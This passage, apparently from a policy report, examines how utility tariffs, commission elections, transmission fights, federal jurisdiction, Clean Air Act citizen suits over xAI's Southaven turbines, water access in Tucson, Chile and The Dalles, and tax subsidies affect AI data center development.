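| Consumers Energy, Michigan | 100 MW | 80% | 15 years |
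| Dominion, Virginia | 25 MW | 85% for power lines, 60% for generation | 14 years |

The 25 MW thresholds apply to many ordinary commercial data centers. Every site in the first section's table of the largest AI data centers would exceed all four thresholds.

### How much of Ohio's demand was real?

Before the tariff, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand (Tomich 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). By February 2026, 5.6 GW remained. AEP Ohio says the tariff removed the "tire kickers," meaning customers who weren't serious.

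The drop came in two stages, according to Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). First, projects totaling about 13,000 MW paid for the engineering study. Then, after AEP Ohio showed those developers their service plans and financial obligations, projects totaling 5,642 MW signed.

So about 17 GW, or 70% of the total fall, dropped out when developers had to pay at most $100,000 for each study and show some proof that they controlled the land. Epoch AI's cost estimates put a 100 MW site at around $3 billion. A developer who gives up over a fee 30,000 times smaller did not have a serious project or had filed the same one with several utilities, so most of that 17 GW seems to have been speculative.

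The other 7.4 GW is harder to judge. Those developers had paid, then left when they saw the contract. Some may have lacked a tenant or the collateral. Others may have had a serious project but disliked the wait. AEP (2025) told PJM it expected the new demand to start only in 2031 and build up through 2035. Any of these developers could have taken a better offer in another state, but no public record shows whether they did.

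The manufacturers' association says the 30 GW was never real. Its president, Ryan Augsburger, says AEP used the number with the press but never as a planning forecast. AEP's figures partly support him. In September 2025 it reported a 38 GW queue to PJM but counted only 11.1 GW of it, or 85% of the 13 GW of projects that had paid for studies. Applying the same 85% to the signed contracts gives 4.8 GW. Measured that way, the tariff cut the forecast by a little over half, which is still a lot but well short of the 80% in the headlines.

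The association also thinks the remaining forecasts are too high, and some of its complaints have held up. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) reports that commission staff found AEP Ohio had overstated growth when it calculated its transmission charge and had counted some data center demand more than once. AEP accepted the corrected numbers.

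### Electing the commissioners

Voters elect utility commissioners in about ten states, while governors or legislatures choose them in most others. In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two of their five commissioners. Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, both Democrats, beat Republican incumbents with more than 60% of the vote each, after a campaign mostly about rising power bills. Data centers were also an issue because Georgia Power, the state's main utility, wanted to build a lot of new infrastructure to serve them.

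On December 19, 2025, the commission approved about 10 GW of new supply for Georgia Power, with the defeated incumbents still voting. The two winners took office in January 2026, but they were a minority on the commission. A utility can spread the cost of new plants over decades, so a later commission can argue about who pays but will struggle to undo the decision to build.

The result shows that utility regulation can decide an election, and commissioners elsewhere have probably noticed. But the old Georgia commission had already acted on large customers before the vote. In January 2025, it allowed Georgia Power to set special terms for customers above 100 MW. A candidate who campaigns against data center costs may disagree with sitting commissioners less about whether to protect households than about how many power plants to build.

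### Campaigns against transmission lines

A transmission line gives residents something more concrete to oppose than a tariff does, because it has to cross particular people's land. PJM selects regional lines, but a state commission usually has to certify that each one is needed before the builder can take land for it.

The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a proposed power line that would run about 67 miles through three Maryland counties. PJM chose it in 2023, as power plants were closing and demand was growing, much of it from data centers in northern Virginia. Farmers and homeowners organized against it, and many refused to let surveyors onto their land. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered more than 100 property owners to let in the developer, PSEG. The Maryland commission nevertheless scheduled its decision for early 2027, much later than PSEG had wanted. Maryland residents have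 thus slowed a project that would help supply data centers in Virginia, where they can't vote.

Delaying a power line can matter because demand forecasts change. PJM approved an earlier line, the Potomac-Appalachian Transmission Highline, in 2007, and residents of West Virginia, Virginia and Maryland fought it for years. Demand growth then weakened, and PJM canceled the line in 2012. Without the delay, the utilities might have built it before anyone noticed it wasn't needed. Customers still had to pay for the abandoned work. Two West Virginia residents, Keryn Newman and Alison Haverty, spent years contesting charges for the utilities' publicity campaign, and a federal appeals court sided with them in 2022.

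### The dispute over federal authority

A large data center involves both state and federal authority. States regulate its electricity purchases because it is a retail customer, but it can strain the interstate network that FERC regulates.

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy told FERC to consider rules for connecting large customers, and proposed that FERC take charge of connections of more than 20 MW to the transmission system. Supporters want one set of rules so that projects can move faster. State regulators worry about losing control over their own customers. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that FERC's orders of June 18, 2026, to the six grid operators stopped short of what the administration wanted.

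The operators had 60 days to respond on five subjects: quicker studies, cost shifting, data centers next to power plants, service for customers who can cut their use, and joint studies of data centers and the generators that serve them. FERC said it would guard against cost shifting between transmission customers and that states must prevent it between retail customers. Consumer advocates from five states responded that the PJM order did not settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). In the worked example, FERC has a say over how much of the $48 million each utility pays, and the state commission decides how much of that a household pays.

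PJM proposed to let new data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan. According to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026), FERC found that the provision for cutting off customers intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. The ruling left the question largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). That is probably good for residents, since a state commission is easier to reach than one in Washington. It is less good if the 13 states adopt different rules and the data centers go to the state with the weakest ones, because a shortage would affect all 13.

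Concerns about who would pay also held up PJM's emergency plan to buy new power supply, and FERC approved only part of it in September. The Department of Energy then pressed PJM in a filing to track whether each data center opens, shrinks or disappears, so that the cost of new plants can go to the customers who caused it (Howland 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

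The grid operators filed their new proposals on November 16 with FERC, which must now judge them. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study data centers and power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own supply, and clearer costs. Commissioner David LaCerte warned in June that FERC would write the solutions itself if the operators failed to. If FERC writes the rules, states could lose some of their say over who connects and when, though probably not over retail bills.

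### The effect on total capacity

The clearest halt to grid connections in Ohio came from AEP Ohio itself, which stopped signing up new data centers around Columbus in 2023 because it lacked the transmission lines to serve them. In the July 2025 decision, the state commission ordered the utility to lift that pause as soon as possible. The rules that consumer advocates won therefore let new data centers sign up again, but at a higher cost.

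Data centers have continued to contract for large amounts of power under AEP Ohio's tariff. The utility had signed 12,219 MW of data center contracts before the tariff and has signed 5,642 MW since, for a total of almost 18 GW by 2035. All its customers together have peaked at 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years. In May 2026, the chief executive of its parent company, AEP, told investors to expect 63 GW by 2030, including 53 GW in Texas and Ohio, WYSU (2026) reported. WYSU describes this as power that AEP will generate, but the figure makes more sense as new demand.

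Outside Ohio, removing doubtful projects from forecasts has changed how much capacity the grid operator plans to buy. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that PJM's emergency purchase could fall from an original target of 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, after utilities cut their forecasts for large customers. That could spare households the cost of plants they don't need. It has little effect on frontier developers, because the projects removed would not have been built.

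There is good evidence that commissions' terms change who pays and greatly reduce speculative requests, but much weaker evidence that they reduce compute. No commission described here has turned away a data center that accepted its terms. Delay is a more serious constraint. A company that wants to train a model in 2027 gains little from a connection in 2031, so a long wait can matter more to it than a high minimum payment. Some companies avoid the wait by installing gas turbines beside the data center.

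## What happens when a data center makes its own power?

A developer that won't wait years for a grid connection can burn natural gas beside the data center to generate power. This takes the project out of the utility's queue, but the developer then operates a power plant, and a large power plant needs an air permit. If a company runs one without a permit, its neighbors can sue in federal court, even when state officials side with the company.

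### Turbines and air permits

A gas turbine burns natural gas and uses the hot gas to spin a generator. Smaller models are mounted on trailers, so a company can rent them and have them running within months. Some developers use them only until the grid connection is ready, while others plan to keep a gas plant on the site permanently.

A turbine's flame is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Turbines also give off fine particles, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde. The Clean Air Act, the main federal air pollution law, requires a permit before anyone builds a "major" source of pollution. In most places a state agency issues the permit. In areas that meet federal air standards, a plant like this is major if it could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. Regulators assume it runs at full power all year unless a permit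 limits it.

Applicants must show with computer modeling that the plant won't push air pollution past federal limits, and the public can comment. The plant must also use the best available control technology, meaning the lowest emissions the regulator finds achievable after weighing cost. For a turbine, that often means a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The regulator can take up to a year to decide on a complete application, so the developer may save less time than it hoped.

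A data center can avoid the delay if its generators qualify as "nonroad engines," which the permit rules for stationary plants don't cover. This category includes the engines in bulldozers, and it can include a portable generator that stays in one place for less than 12 months. The main question in the best-known lawsuit over a data center's turbines is whether a trailer-mounted turbine qualifies.

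### How a citizen suit works

Under the Clean Air Act, private parties can sue a company that breaks an emission rule or builds a major source without the required permit. They first notify the company, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then wait 60 days. During that time, the company can comply, and either government can bring its own case. If either government is already diligently prosecuting the company in court, private parties can't sue over the same violation.

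Plaintiffs also need standing, which means they must show that the company's conduct harms them and that a court could do something about it. An organization can rely on harm to its members. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against Elon Musk's AI company, for example, describes a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines, hears them indoors and wears earplugs at night.

If the plaintiffs win, the judge can order the company to stop until it has a permit, install pollution controls and pay the plaintiffs' legal costs. The judge can also impose civil penalties, but nearly all of that money goes to the US Treasury, not to the neighbors. Because a case can take years, plaintiffs often ask early for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the conduct while the case continues.

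### From Memphis to Southaven

SpaceXAI was called xAI when the dispute began, and the court papers still use that name. Its first data center in the area, Colossus 1 in southwest Memphis, ran partly on more than 30 temporary turbines under a 364-day exemption, according to Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The NAACP and another group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed, and the county's air pollution board ended the appeal by a 6–1 vote that December.

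By then xAI had started again less than ten miles away. Colossus 2, one of the largest AI sites in the world, is in Memphis, but its turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different regulator handles permits. In July 2025 that regulator told xAI that the turbines would need no permits because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). Between August and December the company installed 27 of them, with a total capacity of at least 495 MW.

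The NAACP calculates that those 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is about 63 tons each, so any four would together reach the threshold for a major source. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later, on April 14. Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, two environmental law groups, represent it.

Meanwhile, xAI had applied to build a permanent plant of 41 turbines on the same site. Hundreds of residents came to a hearing in February to oppose the plant. The state's permit board approved the permit unanimously on March 10, at a meeting where no community member spoke in favor, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The permit covers only the new turbines, so it didn't settle the dispute over the ones already running.

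The permit does make a difference to air pollution. xAI said in its application that the 41 turbines could emit over 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants a year in total. The NAACP estimates that the 27 unpermitted turbines could emit more than that in nitrogen oxides alone. The two figures come from opposing sides, but the large gap suggests that pollution controls can cut emissions substantially.

The NAACP also appealed the permit for the 41 turbines. It objects that the board met on an election day, nearly three hours from Southaven, and didn't require offsets, which are emission cuts at other nearby polluters. DeSoto County, where the plant is, officially meets federal air standards, but the NAACP argues that Mississippi's rules require offsets wherever measured pollution exceeds those standards, as smog in the Memphis area does. In November the board heard two days of testimony and upheld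 its decision, according to Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*.

### The case for the company and the state

xAI says it followed the law as its regulator explained it. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the company argues that Mississippi's rules allow temporary mobile turbines to run under certain conditions without the permits the NAACP cites. A company that asks its regulator whether it needs a permit, and hears that it doesn't, has a fair complaint if a court later punishes it. xAI also argued that the NAACP lacked standing and that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional, because they hand private groups a power that belongs to the president.

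The NAACP's answer starts with the federal emission standards for stationary turbines, which cover all but very small ones. Under those standards, a turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle "for portability." The Clean Air Act says an engine subject to those standards can't also be a nonroad engine. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs also say each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long.

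Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, urged the Justice Department to step in to protect "vital state and national interests." The state's regulators say that the permanent plant meets state and federal standards and that no nearby resident will face unhealthy levels of pollution. Mississippi also argues that Congress left states to apply the Clean Air Act under federal supervision, an arrangement lawyers call cooperative federalism, so a private group shouldn't be able to overrule both governments in court if they accept that a plant can run, according to *DOJ, Mississippi recast xAI pollution suit as fight over citizen enforcement* (Miller, 2026). The state still sought penalties in November because SpaceXAI had started building in Southaven without water permits. The company has told investors the penalties could reach $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven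 data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026).

On June 15, 2026, the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the Clean Air Act gives the government a right to end a citizen suit, and that the Constitution would require such a right anyway, because enforcing federal law is the executive branch's job. It also said the data center was critical to national security. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, supported the request, and EPA administrator Lee Zeldin joined it in July.

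No administration had tried this before in a citizen suit against a private company, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. The closest model is the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government and expressly allows the Justice Department to dismiss their suits. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* explains that the department wants the courts to find a similar power in the Clean Air Act, although Congress didn't write one there. The department's position is also in tension with the EPA's rules, since the agency had already ruled that turbines like these need permits before they can run, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

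### Two rulings in October

Judge Debra Brown refused the government's request on October 19. She let the government join the case but found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would let it end a citizen suit on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that it can end the suit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

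On October 30 Brown refused the company's own request to dismiss. She held that the NAACP can sue and that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted. She also upheld citizen suits, reasoning that the plaintiffs sue in their own name over their own harm and so don't exercise the president's power. Brown accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but said that view didn't bind the court.

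She hasn't yet ruled that xAI broke the law. The company has lost much of its main defense, though it may recover some of it on appeal. In October, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, refused to pause the case because Brown hadn't yet ruled on the government's request, a reason that no longer applies. xAI has told that court that the military relies on Grok, its AI model, for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond note that several Fifth Circuit judges expressed doubts about citizen suits in a 2024 dissent.

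### What the penalties could cost

The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, but the court hasn't decided whether to treat the whole plant as one violation or count each turbine separately. For comparison, xAI's Mississippi data center cost $20 billion, according to the Associated Press in the Altoona Mirror's *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution suit against xAI* (2026).

| Violations | Maximum per day | Maximum per year | Share of $20 billion |
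|---|---|---|---|
| 1, for the whole plant | $124,426 | $45 million | 0.2% |
| 27, one per turbine named in the complaint | $3.4 million | $1.2 billion | 6% |
| 57, one per turbine counted in May 2026 | $7.1 million | $2.6 billion | 13% |

The turbines in the lawsuit power Colossus 2, which probably cost about twice as much, judging by Epoch AI's typical figures, so the real shares would be lower. The penalty may also be far below the maximum. Judges consider a company's good faith, where the state's advice should help xAI, but also how much money the company gained by breaking the rules.

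That gain could be large. By Epoch AI's figures, 495 MW can run roughly $11 billion of computing hardware. If the hardware stays useful for five years, each day without power wastes about $6 million of its value. That is more than the $3.4 million a day that 27 violations could cost, so a company that expected to lose in court might still run the turbines and pay. An order to shut them down would be a much greater threat than the penalties.

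Residents can sue separately to seek money for themselves. In June, people living near the plant filed a proposed class action over its noise and vibration. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

### Are the turbines still running?

The lawsuit hasn't visibly reduced xAI's use of unpermitted turbines. The number rose from 27 to 57 by mid-May, a month after the NAACP sued, and in June the NAACP told the court that two more were planned. Earthjustice now estimates that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about three times the figure in the original complaint.

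The NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction on May 6. Its lawyers expected a ruling within six weeks, according to Mississippi Free Press' *xAI Gas Turbines Causing Harm in Southaven, NAACP Argues*, but Earthjustice's list of rulings in the case still showed none on November 22. Angie Davis, a longtime Southaven resident, told Mississippi Free Press in May that people seemed to have given up.

The October rulings may matter more to other developers. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, published before the rulings, noted that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that a state agency's approval doesn't necessarily prevent a private lawsuit. A developer planning to start on trailer-mounted turbines now has a reason to apply for a permit first, and its lenders have a reason to ask for one.

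xAI may replace the temporary turbines at Southaven before the court can order them shut down. The permanent plant should be ready in early 2027, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, and Musk says a new grid connection will bring Colossus 2 almost 1 GW. If the temporary turbines shut down then, an injunction would have little effect, though xAI could still owe penalties for the days they ran.

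## How much leverage does water give?

A company can often design a data center to use far less water, much as it can avoid the queue for grid power by installing turbines. Cooling without water takes more electricity. If a city refuses to supply water, the company may therefore redesign the building and continue the project, as a developer did near Tucson, Arizona.

### How cooling uses water

Evaporative cooling works like sweating. Equipment exposes warm water to moving air, and some of the water evaporates and carries heat away, cooling the rest. Removing one megawatt of heat entirely by evaporation takes about 9,400 gallons of water a day, which the operator has to replace.

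The term "closed loop" can mislead people at a hearing, because the outdoor equipment that cools the circulating liquid sometimes evaporates water. A closed loop saves the most water when the builder pairs it with air cooling, in which fans blow outside air over radiators of the warm liquid. On hot days the air alone can't cool the liquid enough, so the operator also runs large refrigeration machines called chillers. Evaporation cools especially well in dry air, which is one reason developers want to use it in deserts.

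Project Blue, a data center under construction outside Tucson, allows an unusually direct comparison of water and air cooling because its developer, Beale Infrastructure, planned both for the same site at the same maximum power, 286 MW. The City of Tucson's *Project Blue Community Meeting Presentation* (2025) put the first phase's net use with water cooling at 440 acre-feet a year (about 393,000 gallons a day), as much as one golf course or 1,760 houses. The Arizona Daily Star reported that Beale expects to use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day with air cooling.

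| Project Blue, first phase | Water cooling | Air cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Gallons a day | about 393,000 | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| Gallons a day per MW of maximum power | about 1,400 | about 50 to 70 |
| Equivalent in Tucson houses | 1,760 | about 70 to 90 |

Water cooling would have used about as much water per megawatt as six houses. That is far below 9,400 gallons, probably because the design relied on outside air in cooler weather and because servers don't always run at full power. A site that evaporates water all year could use several times as much. Air cooling also needs one to three million gallons to fill the loop, and manufacturers recommend replacing that water every five to ten years. The water-cooled version would have used that much in about a week or less.

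Beale didn't ask for more electricity when it changed the design. It said in a letter quoted by the Arizona Daily Star that "less energy is made available for computing" because more goes to cooling. Suppose the building needs 1.2 MW in total for each megawatt of computing with water cooling, and 1.3 MW with air cooling. These ratios are invented, but they fall within the range Epoch AI uses for overheads. Out of 286 MW, the computers would get 238 MW with water cooling and 220 MW with air cooling, about 8% less.

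Power plants that run on steam use water too. An efficient gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 200 gallons for each megawatt-hour. If plants like that supplied all 286 MW around the clock, they would evaporate about 1.4 million gallons a day, more than three times what the water-cooled data center would have used on site. Solar panels and wind turbines use almost none. *Instream*, from the river protection group WaterWatch of Oregon, says data centers' indirect water use is many times their direct use, but also says that little data exists. A city council can't do much about this water, which may come from another river basin.

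### Who can refuse water

Data centers typically buy water from a city or county utility, according to *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a meeting of experts and residents in Georgia. The utility usually has to serve buildings within its area but has more choice beyond it. Some cities supply water to land outside the city limits only if the owner agrees to annexation, which means joining the city. The council can then refuse the annexation.

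A city that agrees to supply a data center can set terms in a service agreement. Tucson's draft for Project Blue capped the water each site could use and let the city shut off service if the company didn't comply. It also charged about $750 per acre-foot to pay for replacing the water, which would have come to $330,000 a year for the first phase of a $3.6 billion project. The Georgia group proposed higher prices for heavy users and limits during droughts. At prices anywhere near Tucson's, only the limits would matter much to a developer this size.

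Companies that drill their own wells usually deal with a state agency. In the areas around Tucson and Phoenix, Arizona restricts new pumping but honors rights that predate its 1980 groundwater law. Owners can sell some of those rights separately from the land, and a buyer can pump from a new well in the same area with state approval. The state checks that the rights are valid and the well meets its rules, without considering whether a data center is a good use of the water.

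Discharging wastewater can require permission too. Evaporation leaves salts behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water into a city sewer or, with a discharge permit, into a stream. Air cooling avoids most of this discharge. States can also enforce construction permits, but Mississippi's penalty case over SpaceXAI's site in Southaven came after building had started.

### Tucson refuses Project Blue

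Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, had discussed Project Blue with its developers since 2023 and signed a nondisclosure agreement in 2024. On June 17, 2025, the county supervisors approved the rezoning and the sale of 290 acres to Beale. In July, the news site Arizona Luminaria obtained records identifying Amazon's cloud business as the company behind the project.

Beale wanted Tucson to annex the land so that it could use city water for cooling. It would have used drinking water for less than two years, then reclaimed water (treated wastewater) from an 18-mile pipeline that it would pay for. The reclaimed-water works were worth more than $100 million, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* page. Once complete, this site and a second one would have used about 1,910 acre-feet a year, or 6% of the city's reclaimed supply. Beale would also have had to replace every gallon it used.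 The city manager, Tim Thomure, promoted the plan as a way to have private money pay for public infrastructure, and a consultant estimated that it would bring in $97 million in city tax revenue over ten years.

Hundreds of residents doubted that the city could enforce those promises, according to This Is Tucson. On August 6, 2025, the council voted unanimously against annexation, months before its scheduled final decision. Many people thought this would end the project, because the land sale depended on annexation. Beale replied that the condition protected the buyer, so only Beale could waive it. Beale then did so.

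After the vote, Beale Infrastructure called other cooling designs "a viable path" and said it hadn't prioritized them because the city wanted the reclaimed-water infrastructure. It soon switched to air cooling with a closed loop and continued the project under county rules.

The project still needed power. On December 3, 2025, the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's elected utility commission, voted 4–1 to approve a contract between Beale and the utility Tucson Electric Power. According to Arizona Capitol Times' *ACC greenlights energy agreement for TEP to power Project Blue data center* (2025), the contract includes minimum payments and a termination fee, and Beale promised to pay for two new transmission lines. Commissioner Rachel Walden voted no and said she was still wary about whether there would be a data center "at the end of this." In *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona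 Corporation Commission's Approval*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office announced a court challenge to a provision that lets the utility and Beale set rate schedules between themselves.

Opponents then turned to the county. Lee Ziesche of the No Desert Data Center Coalition argued that the supervisors could refuse to complete the land sale, though she acknowledged that Beale would probably sue, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Instead, that December the county reached a new agreement with Beale that requires air cooling and a state-approved water source, so Beale can't simply go back to its first design.

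In 2026 the state approved two wells for a company tied to Beale. The Arizona Daily Star dates the permits to January, and the law firm Gammage & Burnham (2026) dates the approval to May. The underlying rights allow 96.5 acre-feet a year. That is over four times what Beale expects to use, but less than a quarter of what the first phase would have needed with water cooling.

Losing access to water did interrupt construction. In late April 2026 the city discovered that Beale's contractor had obtained a temporary meter from Tucson Water and was trucking city water to the site to control dust. Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center* reported that Thomure ended the arrangement on May 4. Days later the county cited the contractor for dust violations and threatened fines of up to $10,000 a day. The contractor blamed the loss of the meter, and Beale paused work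 while it looked for another source. *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* (Cree, 2026) reported that in July a local recycling business also stopped supplying water to the site after public backlash.

By December 2026 crews had cleared the land and drilled the wells. Beale says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). That may not be much of a delay, because the original plan had the data center starting up in 2027 and construction continuing into 2028.

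The council's refusal cut the project's expected water use on site by about 95%. It probably also drove away the project's customer, Amazon, which pulled out after the switch to air cooling. Amazon hasn't said that water was the reason, and in August its spokesperson had described its work in Arizona only as "standard due diligence." The data center is still being built on the same land, at the same 286 MW. Tucson lost the pipeline, most of the expected city taxes and the right to shut off the water. The site will also use a small amount of groundwater, whereas the long-term plan relied on treated wastewater.

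The council adopted rules for large water users that same month, which may give it more control over the next proposal. Casanova (2026), in *Tucson is set to approve changes for large water users*, reported that environmentalists found a proposed revision too weak because it lacked measurable requirements. Rules for city water customers have little effect on Project Blue because it has its own wells.

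### A court in Chile

Google proposed a $200 million data center in Cerrillos, part of Santiago, and got its first approval in 2020, about a decade into a drought. The plan called for 7.6 million liters (two million gallons) of drinking water a day, according to Semafor's *Chile Google data center gets permit partially revoked*. Fourteen residents and the municipality challenged the approval in an environmental court. The municipality and 13 of the residents later withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v. Evaluation Commission*.

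In February 2022 Google submitted a design with air cooling, according to BTW Media's *Chile partially refuses Google data center permit*. Two years later the court partly reversed the permit and told Google to account for climate change's effects on the Santiago aquifer. Google then abandoned the approval process and said it would start again with an air-cooled project, according to Knobloch's *Potential environmental impact*.

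Google proposed the change in cooling two years before the ruling, so the ruling didn't cause it. The lawsuit and the protests may have, since they came before the proposal. The ruling did make Google start over, even though its new design used little water. In Chile one environmental approval covers the whole project, so a flaw in the aquifer study can hold up everything else. Tucson's council, by contrast, controlled only the annexation and the city's water, and Beale could do without both.

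### When water can stop a project

Water is a stronger constraint where a developer can't spare any power for air cooling or can't find even a small water supply. An air-cooled building still needs water for toilets, fire protection and the first fill of the cooling loop. Project Blue could get that water because Arizona lets people buy and move old groundwater rights. Where nobody will sell such rights, and the city and private suppliers also refuse, a developer might have to truck water in for years. Gammage & Burnham conclude that cities' land and water powers are "real tools" but don't amount to a veto.

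Whether a win on water helps residents depends on their goal. A group worried about wells and rivers can count a switch to air cooling as a success, provided the power doesn't come from plants that use a lot of water. For a group trying to limit AI, the switch reduces computing at that site only slightly, and the group loses an argument that had brought many neighbors to its side.

### The Dalles and the right to know

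To bargain over water, people need to know how much a company uses. In The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,200 people on the Columbia River, it took a lawsuit to find out. Google opened its first data center there in 2006. In 2021 the company offered to spend $28.5 million on wells, tanks and pumps in exchange for tax breaks and a guaranteed amount of water each year, according to *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026).

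That September a reporter for The Oregonian, Mike Rogoway, asked the city how much water Google used. The city refused to say, calling the figure a trade secret. The county's district attorney ordered it to release the records, and the city then sued Rogoway and his newspaper. Google paid more than $100,000 toward the suit, according to *We Now Know How Much Water Google’s Oregon Data Centers Use* (Moss, 2022). The mayor said Google was concerned that competitors would learn how it cooled its servers.

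Google changed its mind, and the city settled in December 2022, agreeing to release ten years of records and provide later figures on request. Google also said it would stop claiming trade secrecy for water use at any of its U.S. data centers, according to *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon's city of The Dalles*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose lawyer had represented the newspaper. So one local records request changed Google's policy nationwide, which the fight in Tucson didn't do.

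The disclosure didn't reduce Google's water use. The company used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. By 2025 its use had reached nearly 550 million gallons, close to 40%, according to The Oregonian's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026). Google says its projects to restore the local watershed benefit the whole community.

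Google's water-use figures have helped opponents in a newer dispute. The Dalles wants Congress to give it national forest land around its reservoir so that it can more than triple the reservoir's capacity without federal environmental review. Mayor Richard Mays says Google "is really not a factor in this at all." But the city's 2024 water plan allows a million gallons a day for an unnamed industrial customer, about what Google was using. The city's population has grown by only about 1,700 in 15 years. The bill has passed the House but still needs the Senate's approval, according to Sierra Club's *Data Centers Are Hogging This Town's Water*. Residents will find it harder to use the figures to cut Google's supply, because the city promised the company its water a year before releasing the records.

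## Do tax breaks give states and towns a hold over companies?

The Dalles gave Google tax breaks as well as water, and many other places that want data centers offer tax breaks too. Forty states subsidize data centers in some form, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group that wants states to repeal the subsidies. A developer may have a legal right to build, but it rarely has a right to a new tax break, so a legislature or council can usually refuse one without much legal risk. The refusal matters only if the company needs the money and can't get it elsewhere.

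### How the subsidies work

States charge businesses sales tax on computers, much as they charge households. A sales-tax exemption removes that charge for data centers. Virginia's covers servers, cooling machines, backup generators and all their replacements. To get it, an operator signs an agreement with the state's economic development agency, normally promising to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs, and to repay the state if it falls short.

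A property-tax abatement waives part of the yearly tax on land, buildings or equipment. Towns and counties can often grant one themselves, which gives them something to bargain with. In Saline Township, some of the developer's promised payments depend on whether it gets a local exemption.

In a tax increment district, a local government uses the growth in property tax from a project to pay for the project's roads, pipes and other costs. Suppose farmland worth $10 million becomes a data center worth $300 million, and the tax rate is 1.5%. The yearly tax rises from $150,000 to $4.5 million. Schools and local governments keep sharing the original $150,000, while the other $4.35 million repays whoever paid for the roads and pipes. When the debt is paid off, the district closes, and schools and local governments share all of the tax.

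### The exemption on a $1 billion site

Suppose a company builds a $1 billion data center and $700 million of that goes to servers and other equipment, close to the share that operators report in Virginia. The sales tax is 6%, and the company replaces all the equipment every five years at the same price, so it buys equipment three times over 15 years.

| State's rule | Tax at opening | Tax on two replacements | Total |
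|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Exemption for the first purchase only | $0 | $84 million | $84 million |
| No exemption | $42 million | $84 million | $126 million |

Two thirds of the exemption's value comes after the site has opened. By then the company has a building and a power connection that it can't move to another state, so the state has more hold over the company when it replaces equipment than when it first buys it. Companies may therefore trust a promised exemption less if legislators could withdraw it halfway through.

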